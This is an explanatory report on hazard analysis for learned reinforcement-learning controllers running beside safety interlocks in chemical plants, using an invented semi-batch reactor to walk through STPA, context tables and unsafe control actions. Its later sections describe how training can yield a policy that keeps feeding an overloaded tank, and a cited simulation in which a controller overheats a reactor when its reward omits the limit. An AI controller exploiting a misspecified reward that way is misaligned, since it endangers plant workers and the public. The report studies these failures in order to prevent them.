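# Hazard analysis of machine-learned controllers that run alongside safety interlocks

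## What is a safety instrumented system, and where does a learned controller fit beside it?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that shuts down all or part of a chemical plant, nuclear reactor or similar installation when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Most of the time it only measures. Separate equipment, the process control system (called the "basic process control system" in the standards), runs the plant from minute to minute, holding temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their targets. Since 2022, a few chemical plants and refineries have used learned controllers for part of this work. A learned controller chooses its actions using a rule produced by training on data or in a simulator, rather than one written by an engineer.

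Hazard analysis means finding out, before an accident, how a plant could hurt people or release what it should contain. In the process industries it is usually a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if a flow or a pressure departed from its design value. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from a diagram of the plant's controllers and the feedback they receive. Both methods require analysts to have some idea of what the controller will do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives two reasons this is hard with current AI: nobody has fully specified the behaviour they expect from it, and its decision-making is opaque.

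### One interlock, from sensor to valve

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two liquids react in a stirred tank and give off heat. A pump steadily feeds in one of the liquids, and cooling water in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The process control system holds the mixture at 150 °C by adjusting the feed and cooling-water valves. As the mixture gets hotter, it reacts faster and gives off heat faster. If it reached 220 °C, the pressure would burst the tank.

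The interlock against this event begins with a temperature sensor in the tank, which sends its reading to a logic solver, a small dedicated computer or a bank of relays. The logic solver compares the reading with a fixed limit of 180 °C and, when the reading passes the limit, cuts the power to a shut-off valve in the feed line. A spring then drives the valve closed. The spring is there so that the valve also closes if the power fails. The valve stays closed until a person resets the interlock. The function has only one input, one threshold and one action, and a technician can check it by sending the logic solver a false reading of 181 °C and watching the valve. The standards call each such function a safety instrumented function, and the SIS of a large plant contains many of them.

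This equipment is used only for the interlock. The process control system has its own temperature sensor, computer and feed valve. The duplication costs money, but without it one broken part could both cause overheating and disable the protection against it. If a single sensor served both systems and stuck at 140 °C, the process control system would cut the cooling to warm a mixture that was already warm enough, and the interlock would never receive a reading above its limit. With separate sensors, that accident needs two failures. Separation also lets engineers retune or reprogram the process control system as often as they like without touching safety equipment that has already been tested.

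An interlock must also be quick enough. Process safety time is the time from the start of a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Suppose the cooling water fails in the illustrative reactor, and the mixture climbs from 150 °C to 180 °C in four minutes and would reach 220 °C after ten. The process safety time is ten minutes, of which six remain when the temperature reaches the 180 °C limit. The sensor, logic and valve together need 20 seconds. Some of the remaining time is also needed because liquid already in the tank keeps reacting after the feed valve closes, so the temperature rises further before it falls. The designers who chose 180 °C had to assume how much unreacted liquid the tank would hold when the valve closed.

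### Demands, trips and the reliability figure

A demand is a plant condition that requires an interlock to act, and a trip is the interlock acting. The two usually occur together, but a sensor that fails with a high reading can trip a plant that is running normally, which interrupts production and forces a restart. The dangerous case is a demand without a trip. This is hard to foresee because an interlock may go years before its first demand, and a shut-off valve that has corroded open looks the same as a working one until it has to close.

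Engineers therefore describe an interlock by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that it does not work when the plant needs it. For a simple interlock with no duplicated parts, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden and T is the time between full tests. The division by two comes in because a hidden failure begins, on average, halfway between one test and the next. If the reactor's interlock suffers a hidden failure once in 100 years and technicians test it every year, its PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands.

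The standards divide these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range. These ranges apply to interlocks with no more than about one demand a year.

| SIL | PFD | Factor by which the interlock reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

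The illustrative interlock, at 0.005, falls within SIL 2. The figure covers the whole chain, so a highly reliable logic solver does not make up for an unreliable valve.

To estimate how often the tank would burst, an analyst multiplies the PFD by the frequency of demands. With one demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.005, the estimate is one burst every 2,000 years. The PFD describes the interlock, but the frequency of demands depends on the rest of the plant, including whatever is running the process.

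### What training puts in place of a written rule

In an ordinary control loop, an engineer can read the formula that sets the valve. The most common kind, PID control, uses the current gap between a measurement and its target, the gap accumulated over time, and the rate at which the gap is changing. Many plants add a layer of advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the targets of the PID loops. Neither method handles every situation, and Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes experienced operators who switch off the automatic control and set the valves themselves when, for example, rain suddenly cools the plant.

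A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy, which is a trained mapping from the readings it receives to the action it takes. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can't tell from any single one of those numbers when the cooling valve will open.

Reinforcement learning is one way to set the numbers. The engineers write a reward, a formula that scores each moment of operation. For the illustrative reactor it might add a point for each kilogram of product and subtract points for cooling water and for every degree away from 150 °C. The training program then runs a simulated plant over and over, tries different valve movements, and shifts the policy towards those that led to higher scores. In symbols, it looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

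r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. So people decide what good operation is worth, and the program works out how to get it. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology calls the design of the reward the key to the whole method.

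A controller may finish training before operation or keep learning during it. The consultancy Adelard mostly assumes that training has finished. A controller that kept learning would need evidence that every change it might make to its own behaviour was safe, and Adelard thinks producing that evidence is infeasible in most cases.

The policy is fixed once training ends, but the plant keeps changing. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and the conditions it operates in. Suppose the simulator for the illustrative reactor had a clean cooling jacket. After two years of operation, scale has built up on the real jacket, so the same cooling valve opening removes less heat than it did in training. The policy still produces a valve position for any set of readings, and an ordinary policy gives no sign when those readings are unlike anything in its training.

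### Three positions for a learned component

This report mainly covers learned controllers that run the process beside fixed interlocks. The controller moves the control valves, or sets the targets of ordinary control loops that move them, and the SIS is unchanged. In the reactor, the policy would adjust feed and cooling, while the 180 °C limit and its shut-off valve would keep their own sensor and logic. A bad action by the policy can then create a demand to which the interlock must respond.

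A learned component may instead only recommend settings, such as a valve position, and an operator decides whether to enter them. The operator may catch a bad recommendation, or may have stopped checking and enter it anyway.

A learned component could instead form part of the protective function. For example, a network could replace the fixed limit of 180 °C and close the feed valve when it predicts from many readings that the reaction is about to run away. Its mistakes would be missed trips or needless ones, and the missed trips would count toward the PFD. The functional-safety standards restrict this use.

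A policy can pass from one position to another without any change to its numbers. That happened in the first plant trial.

### Plants that already run this way

The trial took place on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and has belonged to ENEOS Materials since April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had been setting two of its valves by hand because neither PID nor advanced process control had worked. Yokogawa and JSR built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained a policy on it using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), in a trade-press account of the algorithm, reports that it needs about 30 rounds of learning to achieve stable control in simulation. The companies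 compared the policy with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at this stage typed the policy's proposed valve positions into the control system. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

Yokogawa and JSR say that the existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place and that they had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Their announcement uses "interlock" loosely. The term covers functions inside the ordinary control system, such as a block on starting equipment before certain conditions hold, so it does not by itself show which protections were separate in the way an SIS is. The plant's staff, whom Yokogawa interviewed later, say a little more directly that the plant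 has safety instrumentation and that they can stop the AI and return to normal control. They also recall operators telephoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly another year of operation. Yokogawa and the operator jointly claim that it used 40% less steam than manual control and ran without problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. They also say the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified, which would be a small real-world test of distribution shift. But Yokogawa reports elsewhere that a new version of the model went into service in April 2022, after what seems to be the same shutdown. Perhaps the old model would have worked and the engineers replaced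 it anyway, in which case the year of stable operation is mostly evidence about the new version.

One staff member rated the model 100% reliable. That rating is useful as a statement of trust, but it is very different from a probability of failure on demand (PFD). If demands on an interlock come once in ten years on average, a 35-day run has about a 1% chance of including one.

The refiner ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks have used AI control on a larger scale. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that continuous AI operation of a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery began in January 2023. A crude oil distillation unit at the same refinery followed in January 2024. ENEOS (2024) says the system on that unit monitors 24 key operating factors, draws on up to 930 sensors and adjusts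 13 valves at once, including during a switch between crude oils, when the properties of the feed change. ENEOS claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation, but does not say in that announcement how the system was trained or which protection stayed in place. Its *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several reinforcement-learning controllers were jointly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* says that the safety and interlock functions remained fully intact, but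 much of the article closely follows Yokogawa's announcement. Yokogawa's initial results, from an evaluation that was still going on, were savings of 10% to 15% in amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, and around 5% in power. In the same announcement, an Aramco senior vice president supported the programme in general terms but did not confirm any of these numbers.

For a hazard analyst, the useful figures would be the number of demands on the interlocks before and after the learned controller was introduced, not the savings. Neither Yokogawa's accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili nor ENEOS's announcement about the crude unit gives those numbers.

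Learned controllers are becoming ordinary products. In the setup PTQ describes, Yokogawa's learned controller runs on a separate station above the plant's control system and exchanges data with it over a standard link. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese-language announcement dated 17 November, announces AI functions as a standard part of CENTUM, the control system used at both Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Sales were to begin two days later.

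## How does control-structure analysis find unsafe control actions?

Most older methods of hazard analysis start with a part that fails or a measurement that departs from its design value, and follow the effects. STPA covers failures too, but it is based on a wider account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to STAMP, accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a system do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, or because parts that each work as their designers intended are dangerous in combination.

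In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, could not deploy until switches detected weight on the wheels, because reversing thrust in mid-air is dangerous. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, so they raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The protective function had worked as designed, and the pilots had made a reasonable assumption about it.

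Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods work well when components act independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. A learned controller and an interlock do not quite meet that condition. They have separate sensors and wiring, but they act on the same tank, and the controller's actions over the past hour determine the state of the tank that the interlock has to respond to.

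In the four steps of STPA, analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and then look for reasons those actions might occur. The first three steps don't require any knowledge of how a controller works internally. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) illustrates this with train doors, which are hazardous to open at speed whether a person or a computer program gives the command. The same is true of a neural network, so analysts can do these three steps before anyone has trained one.

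### The example reactor

The tank with the 180 °C limit was enough to explain a single interlock, but explaining STPA takes a fuller example. From here on, a second illustrative reactor replaces the tank, and its numbers are also invented.

The reactor is semi-batch. Operators put one reactant into the tank at the start, and a pump feeds in the other over several hours. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling jacket removes as before. The contents should stay at 90 °C. At 130 °C they begin to decompose, producing gas and more heat than the jacket can remove.

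The interlock has three temperature sensors of its own. When any two of them read 110 °C or more, it closes a shut-off valve in the feed line, so one sensor stuck at a high reading cannot stop a batch, and one stuck at a low reading cannot keep the valve from closing.

Every 10 seconds, a learned controller sets the feed rate and the position of the coolant valve. It receives the tank temperature and the flow rates of feed and coolant. An operator can override the controller and set both valves by hand. The operator can also reset the interlock after a trip, which lets the feed flow again.

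No instrument measures how much of the fed reactant remains unreacted in the tank. In a well-run batch that amount stays small because the reactant is consumed almost as fast as it arrives. If the contents are too cool or poorly stirred, the reaction slows while the pump keeps running, and unreacted reactant builds up. The temperature can look normal or slightly low while this happens. When the reaction later speeds up, all the accumulated reactant can react in a short time, and closing the feed valve does not remove what is already in the tank.

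For this example, the amount of unreacted reactant is "high" if its complete reaction, without cooling, would bring the contents to 130 °C.

### Losses and hazards

A loss in STPA is anything that the people with a stake in the plant find unacceptable. For the illustrative reactor, the list is:

- L-1: People die or suffer injury.
- L-2: Chemicals escape into the surroundings.
- L-3: The reactor suffers damage.
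- L-4: The plant loses the batch.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in its environment. Each hazard carries a reference to the losses it can cause:

- H-1: The reactor contents are at 130 °C or above [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4].
- H-2: The amount of unreacted reactant is high [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4].
- H-3: The batch stays unfinished [L-4].

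Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list of hazards short, usually no more than seven to ten, and not mentioning individual components. "The coolant valve sticks" would be a cause of H-1, and an analyst who listed it as a hazard could easily forget the other causes.

They also recommend drawing the system boundary around what its designers can control. In their nuclear example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind that might carry it to a town belongs to the environment. Similarly, the designers of a chemical reactor do not control the site's cooling-water supply, so it belongs to the environment. A reactor with a high amount of unreacted reactant may stay at 90 °C and finish the batch without trouble, but in the worst case the water supply fails.

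A team could easily leave out H-2. The instruments measure temperature and the interlock acts on it, so a list containing only H-1 and H-3 would look reasonable. Without H-2, the analysis would treat the reactor as safe until it got hot, which is also the assumption built into the interlock.

### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the highest authority at the top and the physical process at the bottom. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows who can command what, and leaves out pipes, cables and physical layout.

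The operator is at the top of the reactor's diagram, with the learned controller and the interlock side by side on the level below. One arrow runs from the operator to the learned controller, for overriding it and handing control back, and another runs to the interlock, for resetting a trip. During an override, the operator's feed and coolant settings go straight to the reactor. The learned controller sends the reactor a feed rate and a coolant valve position, and the interlock can only close the feed. Arrows running up carry one temperature and two flows to the learned controller, three temperatures to the interlock, and all of these readings, plus whether the interlock has tripped, to the operator.

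The diagram alone shows two gaps. No upward arrow carries the amount of unreacted reactant. No arrow connects the learned controller to the interlock either, so after a trip the controller receives a feed flow reading of zero with no indication of why. Leveson and Thomas describe the general case of two controllers that share a process without communicating. They can each act quickly and independently, which is desirable for an interlock, but may do so on wrong assumptions about each other.

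*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The learned controller and the interlock could each keep the unreacted reactant low by stopping the feed, but neither has a direct way to find out how much there is.

STPA calls the model in Ashby's list the process model. It is a controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls, and it can be wrong even when every sensor works. The Mars Polar Lander had touchdown sensors in its legs. According to Leveson and Thomas, unfolding the legs during the descent produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the investigators' most probable explanation.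 The interlock's process model contains only whether two of its sensors read 110 °C or more.

### Unsafe control actions for three controllers

An unsafe control action (UCA) is an action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires.
- The controller gives an action that leads to a hazard.
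- The controller gives a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

Only continuous actions, such as cooling, can be of the last type.

A complete UCA names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard, as in "the learned controller feeds reactant while unreacted reactant is high [H-2]". The context has to be the true state of the plant. "The learned controller feeds reactant when its sensor reads low" mixes the unsafe action with a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

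Rodríguez and Díaz, in *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, consider four types too few for chemical plants, where most valves are partly open, so they add "more" and "less". Leveson and Thomas instead count too much and too little as forms of giving an action, and claim their four types are provably complete. The disagreement is mainly about how to classify unsafe control actions. Even if the four types are complete, an analyst can overlook a context and leave a table incomplete.

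This table applies the four types to the illustrative reactor, with too much and too little under "Given".

| Controller and action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller: feed reactant | UCA-1: Feeds nothing although the reactor can safely take more [H-3] | UCA-2: Feeds while unreacted reactant is high [H-1, H-2]. UCA-3: Feeds faster than the jacket can remove the heat [H-1] | UCA-4: Starts feeding before the contents are warm enough to react promptly [H-2] | UCA-5: Keeps a high feed setting while the shut-off valve is closed, so the feed returns at full rate after a reset [H-2] |
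| Learned controller: cool the tank | UCA-6: Sends no coolant while the reaction gives off heat [H-1] | UCA-7: Sends too little coolant for the heat [H-1]. UCA-8: Sends so much that the reaction slows while the feed continues [H-2] | UCA-9: Increases the coolant too late after the reaction speeds up [H-1] | UCA-10: Cuts the coolant when the feed stops, although unreacted reactant is still high [H-1] |
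| Interlock: close the feed | UCA-11: Leaves the feed open while unreacted reactant is high and the temperature is below 110 °C [H-2]. UCA-12: Leaves the feed open at 110 °C or above [H-1] | UCA-13: Closes the feed while temperature and unreacted reactant are normal [H-3] | UCA-14: Closes the feed after unreacted reactant has already become high [H-1, H-2] | Not applicable: the valve stays closed until a reset |
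| Operator: override the learned controller | UCA-15: Leaves the learned controller in charge while it feeds into a high amount of unreacted reactant [H-2] | UCA-16: Takes over and raises the feed while unreacted reactant is high [H-1, H-2] | UCA-17: Takes over too late to keep the contents below 130 °C [H-1] | UCA-18: Hands control back while unreacted reactant is high and the learned controller's feed setting is above zero [H-2] |
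| Operator: reset a trip | UCA-19: Leaves the feed closed after the reactor has become safe to feed again [H-3] | UCA-20: Resets while unreacted reactant is high [H-1, H-2] | UCA-21: Resets before lowering a high feed setting [H-2] | Not applicable: a reset has no duration |

Some of these actions are obviously unsafe, such as withholding coolant from a hot reaction. UCA-8 is less obvious because extra cooling seems cautious. A policy that overcools the tank keeps the temperature well below 110 °C, but it also lets reactant build up, which could later heat the contents past 130 °C.

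STPA lists the learned controller's unsafe control actions even when an interlock is in place to catch them. Leveson and Thomas explain that STPA is a worst-case method. A safeguard may be insufficient for the situation or may not work, and nobody would deliberately design a controller to take these actions just because a safeguard exists. In his 2013 thesis, Thomas likewise tells analysts not to assume that other barriers are intact, appropriate or sufficient. For the reactor, crossing out UCA-2 because "the interlock will close the feed" would assume that the interlock works when needed, which is the most important thing to check.

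UCA-11 is an unsafe action by an interlock that is working as designed. At 95 °C with a high amount of unreacted reactant, all three sensors read correctly, the logic solver correctly finds the readings below the limit, and the valve stays open. A technician who tested the interlock by simulating a high reading would find nothing wrong. The interlock's PFD doesn't include this case either, because no part has failed.

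### Deriving one UCA from a context table

Before Thomas's thesis, analysts produced tables like the one above mostly by having experienced people meet and think hard. He proposed a more systematic method. The analyst picks one controller and one action, uses the hazards to identify the conditions that could make the action safe or unsafe, and lists every combination of those conditions. For each combination, the analyst considers whether giving the action would be hazardous, including giving it too early or too late. A second pass considers whether withholding the action would be hazardous.

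For the train doors, the conditions are whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Opening the doors is hazardous if the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. If there is an emergency on a stopped train, the doors should open, and a delay in opening them is hazardous.

In the reactor example, the action to analyze is the learned controller feeding reactant. The amount of unreacted reactant, which comes from H-2, is normal or high. The temperature and the state of the cooling come from H-1. The temperature is too cool for a prompt reaction, normal (around 90 °C and below 110 °C), or 110 °C and above, and the cooling is adequate or inadequate for the heat. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, which the illustrative table below merges into six rows.

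| Unreacted reactant | Temperature | Cooling | Is feeding hazardous? | Is not feeding hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Adequate | No | Yes, H-3 |
| Normal | Normal | Inadequate | Yes, H-1 | No |
| Normal | Too cool | Either | Yes, H-2 | No |
| Normal | 110 °C or above | Either | Yes, H-1 | No |
| High | Normal | Adequate | Yes, H-2 | No |
| High | All other combinations | | Yes, H-1 and H-2 | No |

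The last column is "No" where a pause would only delay the batch until conditions improve. Feeding is hazardous in every row where unreacted reactant is high, whatever the temperature and cooling. UCA-2 therefore leaves out temperature and cooling: the learned controller feeds reactant while unreacted reactant is high.

When temperature is normal and cooling is adequate, feeding is the right action if the amount of unreacted reactant is normal, but hazardous if it is high. The learned controller has no direct reading that distinguishes these cases, and the current temperature and flows can be the same in both. A history of the readings might help, because reactant that has not reacted has not yet given off its heat. Thomas's rule that a controller's process model must include at least the conditions that appear in its hazardous contexts catches this kind of gap. Applying the rule to the interlock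 leads to UCA-11, because the feed should close when unreacted reactant is high, but the interlock's process model contains only temperature.

In some contexts, no available action is safe. Thomas also analysed a valve in a nuclear power plant that shuts off the steam leaving a steam generator. Closing it is the right response to a leak as long as other systems can cool the reactor. If they can't, his tables mark both closing the valve and leaving it open as hazardous. The chemical reactor's coolant valve has a milder version of the problem. When the tank holds a lot of unreacted reactant, more coolant slows the reaction and leaves the reactant in the tank, while less coolant lets the temperature rise. No coolant setting removes the hazard while the feed keeps running. Once the feed is closed, holding the contents near 90 °C gradually uses up the reactant, provided the cooling lasts.

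The tables grow quickly. Rodríguez and Díaz needed 64 rows for a polymerisation reactor with two feeds and one cooling valve, before they merged the rows that were plainly safe. A reactor with five control valves, each with three possible states, needed 243. With three states per valve, a controller with 13 valves, like the one ENEOS uses on its crude oil unit at Kawasaki, would need 3¹³ rows, about 1.6 million. Thomas himself calls the full listing a brute-force approach, and proposes generating the rows with software and grouping conditions so that fewer rows are needed.

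A more serious difficulty is choosing the conditions, which Thomas admits still depends on the analyst. In the polymerisation example, Rodríguez and Díaz mark every case in which either feed is absent as safe, because the reaction needs both ingredients, and their remedy for lost cooling is to close the feeds. But closing the feeds doesn't stop the reaction if both ingredients are already in the tank. Their table has columns for the flows into the tank but none for its contents, so an analyst would miss this case even after carefully filling in all 64 rows.

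### Turning UCAs into constraints

A UCA becomes a safety constraint when the analyst reverses it. Two from the illustrative reactor are:

- From UCA-2: The learned controller must not feed reactant while unreacted reactant is high.
- From UCA-11: The interlock must close the feed when unreacted reactant is high, even if the temperature is below 110 °C.

Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a safety constraint too early, because it can hide better ones. Several solutions are possible for the interlock, but the present design has only temperature sensors and a 110 °C limit and implements none of them. Engineers could add a calculation that compares the heat removed so far with the heat that the total feed should have produced, though its accuracy would depend on the flow and temperature readings. They could fit a pump too small to let a dangerous amount of unreacted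 feed build up, which would lengthen every batch. Or they could add a second trip that closes the feed when the contents are too cool to react promptly, although this would miss a build-up caused by poor stirring at 90 °C.

The constraint on the learned controller is just as easy to write down, but getting a trained policy to obey it is harder. How to do that depends on why the policy would break it.

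### The same reactor under HAZOP and FMEA

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team applies guide words to quantities such as flow and temperature. Lecture slides from the University of Oklahoma list guide words including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", and quantities including agitation and reaction. So a good HAZOP team, like an STPA team, could find the build-up of unreacted reactant by considering "less agitation", "less reaction" or "less temperature".

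HAZOP is harder to apply when a policy makes several small changes at once. Suppose the illustrative learned controller runs the tank a few degrees cool, with slightly more feed and coolant than usual. Each change would be only a minor deviation, but together they could build up reactant over an hour. Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez (2025), in *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, make a similar argument about a steel plant in Algeria, where an automatic controller holds the level of molten steel in a mould by changing the casting speed. They argue that slight equipment lag and slight sensor drift, each insignificant alone, could together produce an unsafe control action that traditional methods might miss.

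Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines components one at a time. For the reactor, it would find a shut-off valve that sticks open, a temperature sensor that reads low and a cooling pump that stops. It would describe these failures in more detail than the UCA table, and the list can be used directly in a PFD calculation. For the learned controller, an entry such as "wrong output" is accurate but nearly useless, because the same feed rate can be correct at ten o'clock and dangerous at eleven. UCA-11 does not fit naturally into an FMEA of the interlock because it occurs with every component working.

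Leveson and Thomas make a much bigger claim for STPA, that in all of the many comparisons so far it found every accident scenario that the traditional methods found, plus others, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and they cite presentations at STAMP workshops as support. Rodríguez and Díaz, who also favour STPA, compared it with a published HAZOP of an oil vaporiser and found that STPA analysed the situations they studied more deeply. But the HAZOP had used the guide word "other than" to identify possible water in the oil, which their STPA tables did not cover. They could add it by defining a new hazard, but only once somebody had thought of it. On the example reactor, the equivalent would be a delivery of the wrong chemical to the feed tank. A plant that replaced its existing HAZOP with a UCA table would risk missing hazards of this kind.

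### The trial at the US nuclear regulator

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a trial that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored to test whether its staff could learn STPA and whether it would help them review digital control systems. The trial consisted of six seminars, four workshops and a forum on how STPA relates to probabilistic risk assessment, the numerical method that nuclear regulators already use. The roughly 60 participants included inspectors, researchers, technical reviewers and managers, and their experience ranged from a summer job to more than 20 years.

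The exercises were the most informative part. In one seminar, participants worked individually on the design of a real instrumentation and control system. In the workshops, groups of two to eight worked on two more real systems from the nuclear industry. Each system had contained flaws that the original designers and reviewers missed and that later led to at least one real event, but the participants did not know this until they had finished. Thomas reports that all the groups found real flaws, and that teams of about four or more people gave the most consistent results. The staff concluded that STPA would suitably complement the NRC's existing reviews, and those at the forum thought it would also complement probabilistic risk assessment.

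Because the organisers kept the flaws secret, the trial is better evidence than an analysis of an accident everyone has read about. But they used systems in which traditional methods were already known to have missed something. A fresh team using a traditional method might therefore have found flaws too, and the trial had no such team for comparison. Participants could also ask an expert facilitator about the method, and the investigation's leader co-wrote the STPA handbook.

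The report describes other limits. Attendance depended on who could spare the time, and people who missed sessions were confused afterwards. The sessions gave basic familiarity but could not replace an 80-hour training course. The staff also listed what they would need before relying on STPA in a licence review. They were most concerned about a safety system that has no design diversity (no differently designed equipment to back it up) and whose safety case rests substantially on the claim that STPA or a similar method has identified all the significant hazards. The NRC had no guidance for reviewing such a case and no criteria for judging the analysts' competence. The staff were also unsure what further evidence to demand, and believed that current verification practice would not be adequate.

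## Why would a learned controller take an unsafe action?

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to the ways it could come about, and write each one up as a loss scenario. In some scenarios the command is correct but the plant does not carry it out, for example because the coolant valve sticks. These look much the same whether the command came from a neural network or a formula. When the command is wrong, Leveson and Thomas look for four kinds of cause: the controller's hardware fails or loses power, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, its process model is wrong, or its control algorithm is inadequate. The control algorithm is the rule that turns the process model into an action.

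One of their examples is an aircraft's automatic braking system. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero. The software then treats the aircraft as stopped and gives no brake command, although the aircraft is still rolling. An engineer could find this fault by reading the program, which must contain a condition for "stopped" and a rule for what to do then.

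### The process model inside a network

In the illustrative reactor's policy, the same weights serve as both the process model and the control algorithm, and there may be no boundary between the two. The policy has no variable called "unreacted reactant" and no line of code for what to do when it is high. A policy that uses only the current temperature and flows to choose valve settings may contain no estimate of the tank's contents. One that also receives past readings might contain such an estimate, spread over hundreds of numbers. Or the policy might have learned a shortcut, such as using the time since the batch started, because that time happened to track the unreacted reactant well in simulation.

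Implicit process models are older than neural networks. Leveson and Thomas point out that the three terms of a PID controller represent assumptions about how the process responds, and that wrong assumptions can produce unsafe actions. An engineer knows what each term does and can check it against a test on the plant, but nobody can check a network's weights one by one this way.

There is also no specification to compare the network with. Leveson and Thomas distinguish a control algorithm that programmers implemented wrongly from one that was specified wrongly, but nobody writes out the algorithm for a trained policy. According to Adelard, the training data is in effect the specification, and if engineers could state the right behaviour for every input, they could probably build the system without AI. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the simulator serve as the specification. So an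 analyst who wants to know why the policy might feed an overloaded tank has to examine how it was trained. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and adds the development process to the STPA diagram, because failures in operation may not reveal a root cause in the data or the training.

### A quantity the policy cannot observe

As the context table shows, a tank with little unreacted reactant and a tank with a lot can give the same readings at a given moment. A policy that receives only those readings will set the same feed rate for both.

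Training determines what that feed rate is. In an illustrative scoring scheme, feeding earns 1 point if the tank is safe and loses 100 if it is not, and pausing earns nothing. If a fraction p of these look-alike situations are dangerous, the average score for feeding is

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

which is positive as long as p is below about 1%. Training for the highest average score then produces a policy that feeds every time, including when unreacted reactant is high (UCA-2). This happens even though the simulator contains the hazard and the reward penalises it heavily.

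Analysts can find this cause before training, since the context table already shows which conditions have no reading. After training, they can test the policy on pairs of simulated tanks that match in every reading but differ in their contents. If the policy also receives past readings, the two batches should have been running for the same length of time, so that the policy cannot pass by using elapsed time to tell them apart.

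### A reward that leaves out the hazard

*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated semi-batch reactor among its test problems. The controller sets the feed rate and jacket temperature eight times per batch and is rewarded for the amount of product at the end. The reactor is supposed to stay at or below 420 K (147 °C). The best policy heats it to about 560 K (287 °C) when there is no penalty for exceeding that limit, but keeps it near the limit when there is one.

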